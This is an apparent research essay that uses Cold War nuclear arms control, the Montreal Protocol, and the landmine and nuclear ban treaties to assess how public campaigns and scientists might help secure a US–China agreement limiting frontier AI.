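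As a simplified example, suppose Chinese leaders would lose 20 by accepting an American demand in private. If the threat became public, giving in would also humiliate them, and they would lose another 30, for a total of 50. If they resisted and the United States carried out its threat, they would lose 100.

- They think a private threat has a 40% chance of being real. Resisting costs 0.4 × 100 = 40 on average, which is more than 20, so they give in.
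- They think a public threat has a 90% chance of being real. Resisting costs 0.9 × 100 = 90 on average, which is more than 50, so they give in again.

The private threat is less believable but works equally well because giving in to it does the threatened government less harm. If public humiliation did that government 80 units of harm, giving in publicly would do 100 in total, so it would resist the public threat but still give in to the private one.

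The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 followed this pattern in part. John F. Kennedy privately assured the Soviet government that American missiles would leave Turkey. The Soviets kept the assurance secret, so Kennedy could make the concession without political damage at home. Khrushchev had to withdraw his missiles from Cuba publicly. He could openly claim Kennedy's public pledge not to invade the island as a gain, but not the removal of the missiles from Turkey.

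For AI campaigners, this means that demanding an agreement has a different effect from demanding that Beijing give way. The San Francisco protesters who asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint ban did not humiliate either leader. A campaign that presents a limit as a victory over China would make it harder for Xi to sign, and Chinese nationalists could make it harder for Trump by celebrating an American retreat.

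Campaigners can make a limit politically safer before talks begin, and they can press senators once there is a text. During the bargaining, diplomats usually prefer secrecy because it lets them test a concession without provoking opposition. Putnam cites the secret talks in which American and Iranian officials tried to trade arms for hostages. Both governments seem to have wanted a deal, but the talks collapsed when they became public.

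That example also shows a drawback of secrecy, since many Americans had good reason to object to the arms sales. In AI talks, secrecy could hide exemptions for favoured companies until the two governments had settled the terms. Only the bargaining can stay secret, though. Laboratories have to know about a limit to comply with it, so most of an AI agreement would eventually become public. Kurizaki's argument concerns threats in a crisis, so it doesn't show that a lasting agreement to restrain AI could survive without public support.

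### Where the theory fits AI badly

If the American government is the main obstacle to an AI limit, the theory implies that mass mobilisation is important even though it can't influence Beijing. If Beijing is the main obstacle, the same pressure helps only when Chinese leaders could concede more and believe that Washington cannot. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence which government is the main obstacle.

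The single scale in the example also doesn't show what each country would give up. A cap on training at 40 might be easy for Beijing to accept and hard for Washington if it slowed the leading American companies more than China's. Governments can solve some of these problems by trading concessions on different subjects. At Bonn, leaders won support at home for unpopular policies by obtaining something else their citizens wanted. Putnam advises negotiators to aim such benefits at people whose support is in doubt, as Jimmy Carter did when he offered wavering senators public works for their votes on the Panama Canal. A Chinese pledge to buy American farm goods could therefore help an AI agreement more than a larger economic gain spread across the United States.

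A bigger weakness is that simple versions of the theory treat leaders' beliefs about risk as fixed. In the invented example, China accepts 0–10 because its leaders see frontier AI mainly as a source of growth and military strength. If they came to believe that an uncontrolled system could destroy their own rule, they might accept anything up to 60, even without pressure from citizens or threats from foreign governments. The assumption is reasonable for most trade disputes, because a minister knows roughly what a tariff does. But experts still disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, so new evidence could change a leader's mind completely.

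Putnam warned political scientists not to ignore persuasion. He argued that where people are uncertain, messages from abroad can change minds and encourage those in a minority at home. One reluctant German accepted the Bonn plan because even the Bank for International Settlements, a cautious organisation of central bankers, supported it. A warning about AI from a scientific body that Beijing respects might similarly persuade a doubtful official.

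But Putnam expected persuasion of this kind to work best between countries with close relations, and more often in economic than in military talks. Pressure from a country that people regard as an adversary can backfire. The United States and China lack close relations, and their talks about frontier AI are closer to military talks than to economic ones, so a warning from Chinese scientists would probably carry more weight in Beijing than one from the American government.

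Persuasion can also make an agreement less likely. If generals convinced Xi that the first country to build a much stronger AI system would dominate the other, he might refuse even a weak limit. American officials could reach the same conclusion, and a president who believed them might resist a treaty no matter how many voters wanted one.

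## What did peace movements contribute to nuclear arms control?

Peace movements in the United States and Western Europe several times pushed their governments towards nuclear arms talks during the Cold War, but they had little influence on the treaties' terms. The arms treaties of 1963 and 1987 bound both superpowers, whereas no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tolerated no independent movement of any size. Its leaders took advice on arms control from a few scientists and doctors, some of whom worked closely with Western colleagues. A US–Chinese agreement on AI would face a similar imbalance.

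### Fallout and the test ban

In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific that was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Radioactive dust from the test fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The tests spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance that reached children through milk.

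A protest movement grew out of this fear. In November 1957 the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, introduced itself with a newspaper advertisement signed by 48 prominent Americans. By 1960 tens of thousands of people were joining the Easter march from Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory at Aldermaston to London. Women Strike for Peace claimed that 50,000 women in 60 American cities took part in its first protest, in November 1961.

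Dwight Eisenhower's administration felt public pressure over nuclear testing early. In May 1954 he complained to his National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later warned him that the political losses from further testing would outweigh "the slight military gains", as quoted in Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission still wanted to test. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced a halt to its tests, which made the American position harder to defend abroad, and that autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began a moratorium. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing during a crisis over Berlin.

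Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE, helped restart the test ban talks. Wittner, in *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, describes how Cousins carried messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev after the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory because he believed Kennedy would settle for about that many, and he felt betrayed when Kennedy asked for more. In April 1963 Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev and got him to accept that there had been an honest misunderstanding. He then urged Kennedy to give a speech about peace and wrote a draft for it. Kennedy gave the speech in June, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Cousins helped run the campaign for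 ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave SANE, Women Strike for Peace and the chemist Linus Pauling most of the credit for pushing the president towards the 1963 test ban treaty, according to History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*.

But both leaders also had strategic reasons to sign that did not depend on protest. Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers, and he hoped above all to stop China from becoming one of them. American officials discussed joint military action with Moscow against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China as the country that refused to cooperate on such an emotional subject.

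The treaty also fell well short of the end to all testing that campaigners wanted. Negotiators had spent years on such a ban, but underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes without inspectors. Washington at first wanted about 20 inspections a year, and Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six, but Moscow would not go above three. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The American Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty, accepted it on conditions that included continued testing. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop weapons by making underground tests routine.

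Both explanations are partly right. Protest explains why the talks focused on testing, and fallout in particular, while military bargaining explains why the treaty went no further. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf notes in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018) that Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other ideas, such as sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, until American and foreign protest made a test ban the priority.

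### The Nuclear Freeze and Reagan

Ronald Reagan became president in 1981 with plans for a large nuclear build-up, and some of his officials talked openly about fighting and winning a nuclear war. A year earlier, the researcher Randall Forsberg had proposed a "freeze" in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner records in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the idea won over churches, trade unions, professional bodies and most of the public, and that the Democratic Party put it in its presidential platform.

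About a million people attended a rally for a nuclear freeze in New York on 12 June 1982, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026). That November, voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a watered-down freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October.

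The two governments never agreed to a freeze, but supporters of the movement claim that their campaign brought Reagan to the negotiating table. Knopf found that Reagan's administration had meant to put off new talks until it had modernised its weapons, but that the freeze campaign led it to agree to talks sooner and hurry to prepare its own proposals. Talks on long-range weapons opened in Geneva in the same month as the New York rally. The rally can't have caused the decision to hold them, because Reagan had set out his proposal in May, but the campaign had been growing for two years by then.

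Knopf's *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998) tests the idea statistically over the whole Cold War. It finds that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms control, even after allowing for other influences, but that it had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. Knopf had marched for a nuclear freeze as a student and worked for a group that opposed a new missile, so he had some reason to hope for the first finding, but not the second.

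Reagan fought the peace movement hard, and in November 1982 he claimed that "Soviet agents" had instigated it (Wittner, *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*). Yet the conservative activist Terry Dolan complained that the movement had "co-opted the administration" by setting the subject of debate.

The case against the movement's influence begins with the talks of 1982, which produced no treaty and broke down the next year. In March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, a plan to shoot down missiles from space, which was close to the opposite of a freeze. He then won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat who supported the freeze, so voters who liked the idea evidently did not require a candidate to support it. Reagan also disliked nuclear weapons himself, which could have led him to negotiate without the movement, though Knopf thinks the movement may have helped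 to bring that dislike out.

### Missiles in Europe

The dispute over medium-range missiles in Europe is harder to interpret, because the protesters lost and then got most of what they had asked for. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any capital in Western Europe, and NATO decided to respond by deploying American Pershing II and cruise missiles.

| Date | Event |
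|---|---|
| December 1979 | NATO decides to station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks in the meantime |
| October 1981 | About 300,000 people demonstrate in Bonn |
| November 1981 | Reagan proposes the "zero option": no American missiles if Moscow scraps its own |
| March and June 1983 | West German and British voters re-elect governments that support the deployment |
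| October 1983 | About 550,000 people demonstrate in The Hague |
| November 1983 | The West German parliament approves the missiles by 286 votes to 226, the first ones arrive in Europe, and Soviet negotiators walk out |
| March 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev takes power in Moscow, and arms talks resume |
| December 1987 | Reagan and Gorbachev sign the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which scraps all land-based missiles of this range |

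The best evidence that the protesters had influence is the zero option. On the evening Reagan announced it, the State Department official Richard Burt told Mary Kaldor, a leading British campaigner, that his side had got the idea "from your banners", according to History News Network. The banners had read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Burt was joking, and many people suspected that Washington had chosen the proposal because Moscow was bound to refuse it. But when Gorbachev accepted something close to it in 1987, Reagan could hardly reject an offer he had made publicly, even though several Western strategists had doubts.

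People who credit Western strength for the treaty draw the opposite conclusion from the same dates. Moscow refused the zero option in 1981, when NATO had no such missiles in Europe to give up, and accepted it after NATO had deployed them. They argue that if the marchers in Bonn had stopped the deployment, Soviet leaders would have had no reason to trade away the SS-20s. The argument is strong, and it suggests that the treaty depended on both the protesters' success in 1981 and their defeat in 1983.

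Deployment doesn't explain the timing, though. The missiles arrived four years before the treaty, and for much of that time the obstacle was Star Wars, Reagan's missile defence programme. Moscow would agree to deep cuts only if Washington limited the programme, and Reagan refused. Von Hippel (2013), in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*, describes how the deadlock ended. Criticism from American physicists had led Congress to restrict Star Wars to research, which made it look less threatening. In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to stop making other agreements depend on limits to Star Wars. The physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued publicly that the programme would fail on its own. Gorbachev quickly agreed to drop the condition.

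Gorbachev also had his own reasons for wanting a deal. Snyder (1988) argued that Gorbachev's domestic reforms required cheaper military policies and calmer relations with the West, and that the armed forces had lost much of their power in the ruling coalition. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) went further and attributed the change mostly to Soviet economic decline, which in their view made retreat attractive whatever ideas were circulating. Decline explains why Soviet leaders wanted to spend less, but a declining power can also become more aggressive, or cut its budget without letting in foreign inspectors. Gorbachev's advisers may therefore also have influenced his choice.

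According to von Hippel, Soviet scientists advised their government to rely on cheap countermeasures to Star Wars, such as decoys, and it phased out most of its own missile-defence programmes. His account counts against a popular version of the Western-strength argument, that Star Wars bankrupted the Soviet Union by forcing it to compete.

### The peace group that Moscow would not allow

On 4 June 1982, eight days before the rally in New York, eleven people announced the founding of the Group for Establishing Trust between the USSR and the USA in the Moscow apartment of an artist, Sergei Batovrin. Its members insisted that they were not dissidents. According to The Press' *K.G.B. clamps down on group* (1982), the group was new in being independent, as every other Soviet peace group had official approval and blamed the United States alone for the arms race.

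Within days the police had detained and questioned members, cut off their telephones and cordoned off their apartments. In August, after Batovrin tried to exhibit paintings dedicated to the victims of Hiroshima, the authorities confined him to a mental hospital for a month, according to The Spectator (1983). The group survived and gained branches in several cities, including Leningrad and Riga. CSCE's *Documents to Establish Trust Between US and USSR 1984* (1984) lists one of the group's papers, a statistical analysis of the reasons for its repression. By 1984 Batovrin was editing the group's bulletin from New York. There is no sign that the group changed a Soviet decision about weapons.

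Western governments used this contrast against their own protesters. French President François Mitterrand remarked in 1983 that the pacifists were in the West and the missiles were in the East. The argument was that if only one side's public could protest, protests could only weaken that side.

The charge of one-sidedness was partly unfair. The freeze proposal would have bound both superpowers, and European protest banners named the Soviet SS-20 as well as the American missiles. But some Western campaigners did hesitate over the Moscow group. According to a pamphlet in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, they heard about the group partly from sources hostile to the peace movement, and the state had refused several of its members permission to emigrate.

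The evidence doesn't support the prediction that Western protest would disarm only the West. NATO deployed its missiles on schedule except in the Netherlands, where the government delayed its decision until 1985 and the INF Treaty was signed before any missiles were deployed. The large unilateral reductions of the later 1980s were Soviet. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return.

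The protests may still have weakened the Western bargaining position. As long as they had a chance of stopping the deployment, Soviet negotiators had good reason to wait, since they might not need to make concessions to prevent it. Their walkout in November 1983, once the missiles began to arrive, fits that explanation. An American movement that seemed likely to slow AI development at home, whatever China did, would give Beijing the same reason to wait.

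### Scientists and doctors with access

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study how outsiders influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concluded that cross-border networks of scientists, doctors and activists were sometimes crucial in moving Soviet leaders towards moderate policies, because they supplied a closed society with information and ideas.

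The main networks were small and respectable. The Pugwash conferences had brought together Soviet and Western scientists since 1957. Two cardiologists, the American Bernard Lown and the Soviet Evgenii Chazov, led International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, founded in 1980. Chazov had treated Leonid Brezhnev and other Soviet leaders, which gave him access that protesters lacked.

These contacts could influence policy on major weapons. In the late 1960s American physicists convinced senior Soviet colleagues that missile defences were futile because simple countermeasures would beat them, and dangerous because the other side would build more missiles. Jeremy Stone, of the Federation of American Scientists, went to Moscow five times to make the case. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. In a Soviet report that year, Mikhail Millionshchikov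 credited Pugwash with proposals that led to six agreements, including this treaty and the 1963 test ban. He took part in Pugwash himself, so he had an interest in making it look important.

Evangelista (1995) explains in *The paradox of state strength* when access to leaders changed policy. Before 1989 it was very hard for outsiders to reach the Soviet leadership, but a proposal that won over the leader became policy because the Communist Party had a monopoly on power. After 1989 outsiders could campaign much more freely but achieved less, because Gorbachev had lost control and faced many rival pressures. The American system was easier to enter, but scientists there competed for attention with companies, officials and other lobbies, so they needed allies in Congress and public support.

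A reformer in the Kremlin helped but was not always necessary. In August 1983, under Yuri Andropov, a former head of the KGB, Moscow suspended tests of anti-satellite weapons. Physics Today credits discussions between Soviet and American scientists with helping to persuade it. The suspension also suited Soviet interests, because it put pressure on Washington soon after Reagan's Star Wars speech.

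### American seismographs in Kazakhstan

A 1986 project shows how this influence worked. In August 1985 Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that nobody could verify a halt to underground testing. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist close to Gorbachev, suggested to the American physicist Frank von Hippel that a private organisation might do the monitoring instead.

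The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, took up the idea. At a workshop in Moscow, its physicist Thomas Cochran proposed seismograph stations to record ground tremors around each country's main test site. Velikhov consulted colleagues and officials over a weekend, and on 28 May 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement. Its purpose was to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986).

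The Soviet military strongly opposed the plan. To satisfy the generals, the Americans agreed to switch off their instruments if Soviet testing resumed (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The team began to set up its first station, near the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. The Central Committee's resolution approving the project, dated the same day, also ordered the party's propaganda department to publish an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and show a station on television. Many members of the Politburo disliked the openness, and Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the work should go ahead. By Velikhov's own account, he replied that the Americans were already there.

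In August the House of Representatives voted for a moratorium on all but the smallest tests, provided that the Soviet Union reciprocated. The Senate agreed six years later, in 1992, when Congress suspended American testing through a spending bill. In 1996 governments completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the United States still hasn't ratified it.

The project succeeded because it served several people's aims. Gorbachev wanted to defend his moratorium and trusted Velikhov, and American opponents of testing needed an answer to the argument about verification. In February 1987 Velikhov also proposed showing Americans a laser site that the Pentagon had portrayed as an anti-satellite weapon, but the Central Committee refused within a week. Its staff feared that visitors would see how old the equipment was. Velikhov got permission only in 1989.

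Much of this story comes from participants, who had reason to remember their own part as important. Von Hippel is fairly candid about the limits of his role. He wrote that Soviet reformers were using him "to provide foreign support for their proposals". Like the foreign governments at the Bonn summit, he strengthened people who already wanted the policy.

### What carries over to AI

The Cold War cases support a division of labour in which American voters push for talks and scientists make the case in Beijing. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, is cautious about extending his findings to China. The Soviet economy was in relative decline, whereas China's has been growing relative to America's. Contacts between Soviet and Western scientists were rare enough to be special, but Chinese and American researchers meet often. He leaves open whether Chinese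 scientists have privileged access to their leaders, and whether those leaders could carry out the advice against resistance from the security establishment.

The cost of restraint is also different for AI. Khrushchev observed that missiles "are not cucumbers", because one cannot eat them, and that beyond a certain number they were a waste of money. Soviet leaders could therefore treat arms control as a saving, but Xi would have to treat an AI limit mainly as a sacrifice because AI systems earn revenue.

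Limits on AI would probably be harder to verify too. In 1963 the superpowers banned the nuclear tests that they could detect from outside each other's territory. Even underground tests shake the ground, and in 1979 instruments in Norway picked up a half-kiloton blast in Kazakhstan, 4,000 kilometres away. Training an AI system produces no comparable signal, so verifying a limit would depend on tracking chips and inspecting data centres. American scientists first placed instruments near a Soviet test site in 1986, 28 years after an expert conference in Geneva proposed a network of monitoring posts. Diplomats are unlikely to have that much time with AI. Governments may also refuse inspectors in order to hide weakness, as Soviet leaders did. Beijing, for example, might not want Americans to see how few advanced chips it has.

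Like the 1963 test ban, an AI agreement could cover only what is easy to check, such as very large data centres. Developers might then move to smaller or more dispersed training runs, as the superpowers moved their tests underground. Such an agreement could also weaken the movement that won it. According to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, disarmament groups shrank after 1963 as many activists thought the nuclear crisis was over and others were tired or turned to the Vietnam War.

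Public pressure works through different channels when the developers are private companies. Governments paid for nuclear weapons, so Congress could stop American tests by attaching a condition to a budget. Investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so a legislature would have to regulate companies that can lobby against it and sue. On the other hand, nobody could boycott the Strategic Air Command, but customers and staff can put pressure on AI companies directly, as they did on OpenAI over its Pentagon deal.

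A treaty can achieve most of its purpose without including every competitor. France and China refused to sign the test ban and went on testing in the atmosphere for years, but the treaty still ended most of the fallout because the superpowers had caused nearly all of it. The United States and China together account for a similarly large share of frontier AI. But exploding a few bombs did not make a country outside the test ban a rival to the superpowers, whereas a single developer outside an AI agreement might catch up with those inside it, particularly if it could copy their published research or download their models.

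## Have campaigns won treaties that bind the great powers?

PauseAI cites two agreements as precedents for an AI treaty, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on CFCs and a 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons. Both bind the United States and China, but marches and petitions contributed little to either. Campaign groups played a much larger part in the treaties banning landmines (1997) and nuclear weapons (2017), but the United States, China and Russia have joined neither. Since 2013 campaigners have also sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2026 they again failed to get governments to start negotiating one.

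| Agreement | Who pushed for it | United States and China | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs, 1987 | Scientists, environmental groups, the US government, then manufacturers | Both joined | Production almost ended |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | The Red Cross, Sweden, Human Rights Watch | Both joined | No army is known to have used lasers built to blind |
| Landmines, 1997 | Campaign groups and Canada | Neither joined | Trade in mines collapsed, but five European members have left |
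| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Campaign groups and states without nuclear weapons | Neither joined | No nuclear-armed state has joined |
| Autonomous weapons, not yet agreed | Campaign groups, the Red Cross, about 100 states | The US opposes binding rules; China abstains | Two more years of talks |

### CFCs

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and federal regulators banned most of them in 1978. Consumers gave up little, because other sprays and roll-on deodorants worked about as well.

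A lawsuit probably did more than consumers to bring about the Montreal Protocol. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs further, and the settlement committed the agency to a decision in 1987. American manufacturers now faced possible new rules at home that their European competitors might escape. In 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, could also hope to sell the substitutes.

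Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) uses Environmental Protection Agency estimates to explain why the United States strongly supported the Montreal Protocol. The agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion. A government that accepts the race argument about AI expects no comparable gain from acting alone.

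Public opinion helped at one point in the negotiation of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1987 the press reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, had suggested hats and sunglasses as an alternative to a treaty. The resulting ridicule embarrassed the treaty's opponents inside Ronald Reagan's administration, and Reagan backed deep cuts in the chemicals. The Senate approved the protocol 83 to 0.

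China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987 but joined in 1991, after members had given it financial reasons to join. The protocol required members to stop buying CFCs, and later some goods containing them, from countries outside it, so China's growing refrigerator industry could have lost export markets. In 1990 members also set up a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to other chemicals, starting with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million if China and India joined. No campaign by Chinese citizens played a visible part in the decision.

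A payment on that scale seems unlikely to persuade Beijing to limit AI. China's reported $295 billion plan for data centres is more than a thousand times the size of the fund in its first three years. Trade penalties look more useful, since members of an AI agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax the restrictions instead.

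CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 American scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and measurements from South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell. As with the public complaints about polluting factories, outsiders were asking Beijing to enforce a rule it had already accepted.

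### Blinding lasers

The blinding laser protocol is a precedent for persuading elites more than for mobilising the public. It is part of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The Convention's members decide by consensus. Sweden and Switzerland raised the subject in the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then brought together eye specialists, lawyers and military experts, who described how permanent blindness would affect soldiers and the countries that had to care for them.

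The Pentagon, which was developing several laser systems, resisted a ban. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes. That year a Chinese state company was offering a portable laser that could injure eyes, so American officials had to consider that their own pilots might be victims. In September the defence secretary, William Perry, renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted the protocol the following month. China joined in 1998 and Russia in 1999, but the United States did not join until 2009.

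None of the great powers gave up much by accepting the protocol on blinding lasers. It bans only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies can still use lasers to aim weapons, dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors. They also had other ways to stop an enemy soldier. The protocol has no inspections, which governments accepted partly because cheating would have brought so little advantage. A government that thinks frontier AI could decide a war would expect a much larger advantage from cheating on an AI treaty.

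### Landmines

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and more than a thousand groups eventually joined. French supporters built pyramids of shoes to represent lost limbs, and in January 1997 Princess Diana walked through an Angolan minefield. Surgeons and mine clearers supplied evidence about injuries. The cause was popular, but much of the work was professional lobbying alongside sympathetic governments.

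The campaign first sought a ban through the weapons convention, whose members agreed in 1996 only to tighter restrictions on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments that wanted a complete ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign one. At the final negotiations in Oslo, a two-thirds majority could adopt the text, so no government had a veto. Bill Clinton wanted a nine-year delay for some duties and an exception for the mines that protected South Korea. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. China and Russia, which stayed outside the process, said they needed mines to defend long land borders. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

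Countries that never joined the Mine Ban Treaty changed their behaviour anyway. The United States laid no significant number of anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War, and it last made them in 1997. China stopped exporting the hardest-to-detect types, destroyed old stocks, and has for years voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the ban. Legal trade in the mines almost disappeared. Known casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that even governments outside the treaty came to justify their conduct by its standard.

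Some of this would have happened without the treaty. Congress stopped American exports in 1992, when the campaign had barely begun. China was fighting no wars and gave up little by making its commitments. Russia, by contrast, has used mines on a huge scale in its war in Ukraine. US policy has changed with the president. Barack Obama and Joe Biden limited the use of mines to Korea, and Donald Trump loosened the limits in 2020, but Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research arm, lists the United States as a possible recent user in its 2026 report, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026).

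The most serious setback to the Ottawa Convention has been the withdrawal since December 2025 of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia. Finland cited its worsening security, and its exit took effect on 10 January 2026, six months after it gave notice, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention* (2026). Finland now plans to acquire a million mines, Overton (2026) reports in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February.

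Ukraine cannot leave in the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it says it has "suspended" the treaty, although Canada, the UN and legal experts say the text does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor found that Ukraine was producing new mines, some 3D-printed for dropping from drones. Worldwide, mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

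The treaty still has about 162 members, and Lebanon joined this year despite the fighting there. But these withdrawals are worrying for anyone who hopes to restrain AI by the same route. The five governments left because a powerful neighbour had never accepted the ban and had shown that it would use the weapon, not because they had stopped believing that mines maim civilians.

### The nuclear weapons ban

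The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which started in 2007, copied the landmine strategy. ICAN and states without nuclear weapons, including Austria and Mexico, moved the subject from disarmament bodies, where the nuclear powers could block a treaty, to the UN General Assembly, where they could not. In July 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year.

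All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations for the 2017 nuclear ban treaty. The United States, Britain and France declared that they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". China had abstained rather than objecting when a UN committee voted in 2016 to start the negotiations, but it did not take part in them.

The first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty (TPNW) opened in New York on 30 November 2026 to draw up a five-year plan. The treaty has 75 member states, and another 26 have signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The president of the General Assembly told the conference that the world had more than 12,000 warheads and that he expected the number to grow. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had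 expired in February. Members discussed a mechanism for verifying disarmament and the danger of AI in nuclear command systems, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the discussion.

Supporters say the treaty works by making nuclear weapons shameful, which takes time. In 2020 American diplomats urged governments that had ratified it to withdraw, evidently because they thought it could do their policy some harm. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided in 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. None of this has visibly altered any country's arsenal. Less demanding texts have not won over the nuclear powers either. In October 2026, 150 countries in a UN committee supported a Japanese resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons, while China and Russia voted against it and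 the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### Autonomous weapons

The campaign against autonomous weapons is the ongoing campaign closest to AI. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that now has more than 300 organisations, began calling for binding rules in 2013, and members of the weapons convention have discussed the subject since 2014. The coalition wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The UN secretary-general, the ICRC and the Pope also want binding rules.

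Support at the UN has been broad and almost flat:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The campaign therefore has few governments left to win over, but they include the ones that matter most. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution, before Trump returned to office, but against the 2026 resolution, which called for negotiations. Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea also opposed it.

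China abstained in October 2026. At a security forum in May, Meng Xiangqing, who led the Chinese delegation, said China opposed lethal weapons without human control and supported a binding agreement "when conditions are mature" (Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*). Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. In 2018 China proposed defining unacceptable autonomous weapons as, among other things, impossible to switch off and able to develop beyond what humans expected. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on those terms would restrict China very little. While the United States and Russia block negotiations, China can also support a treaty without having to sign one.

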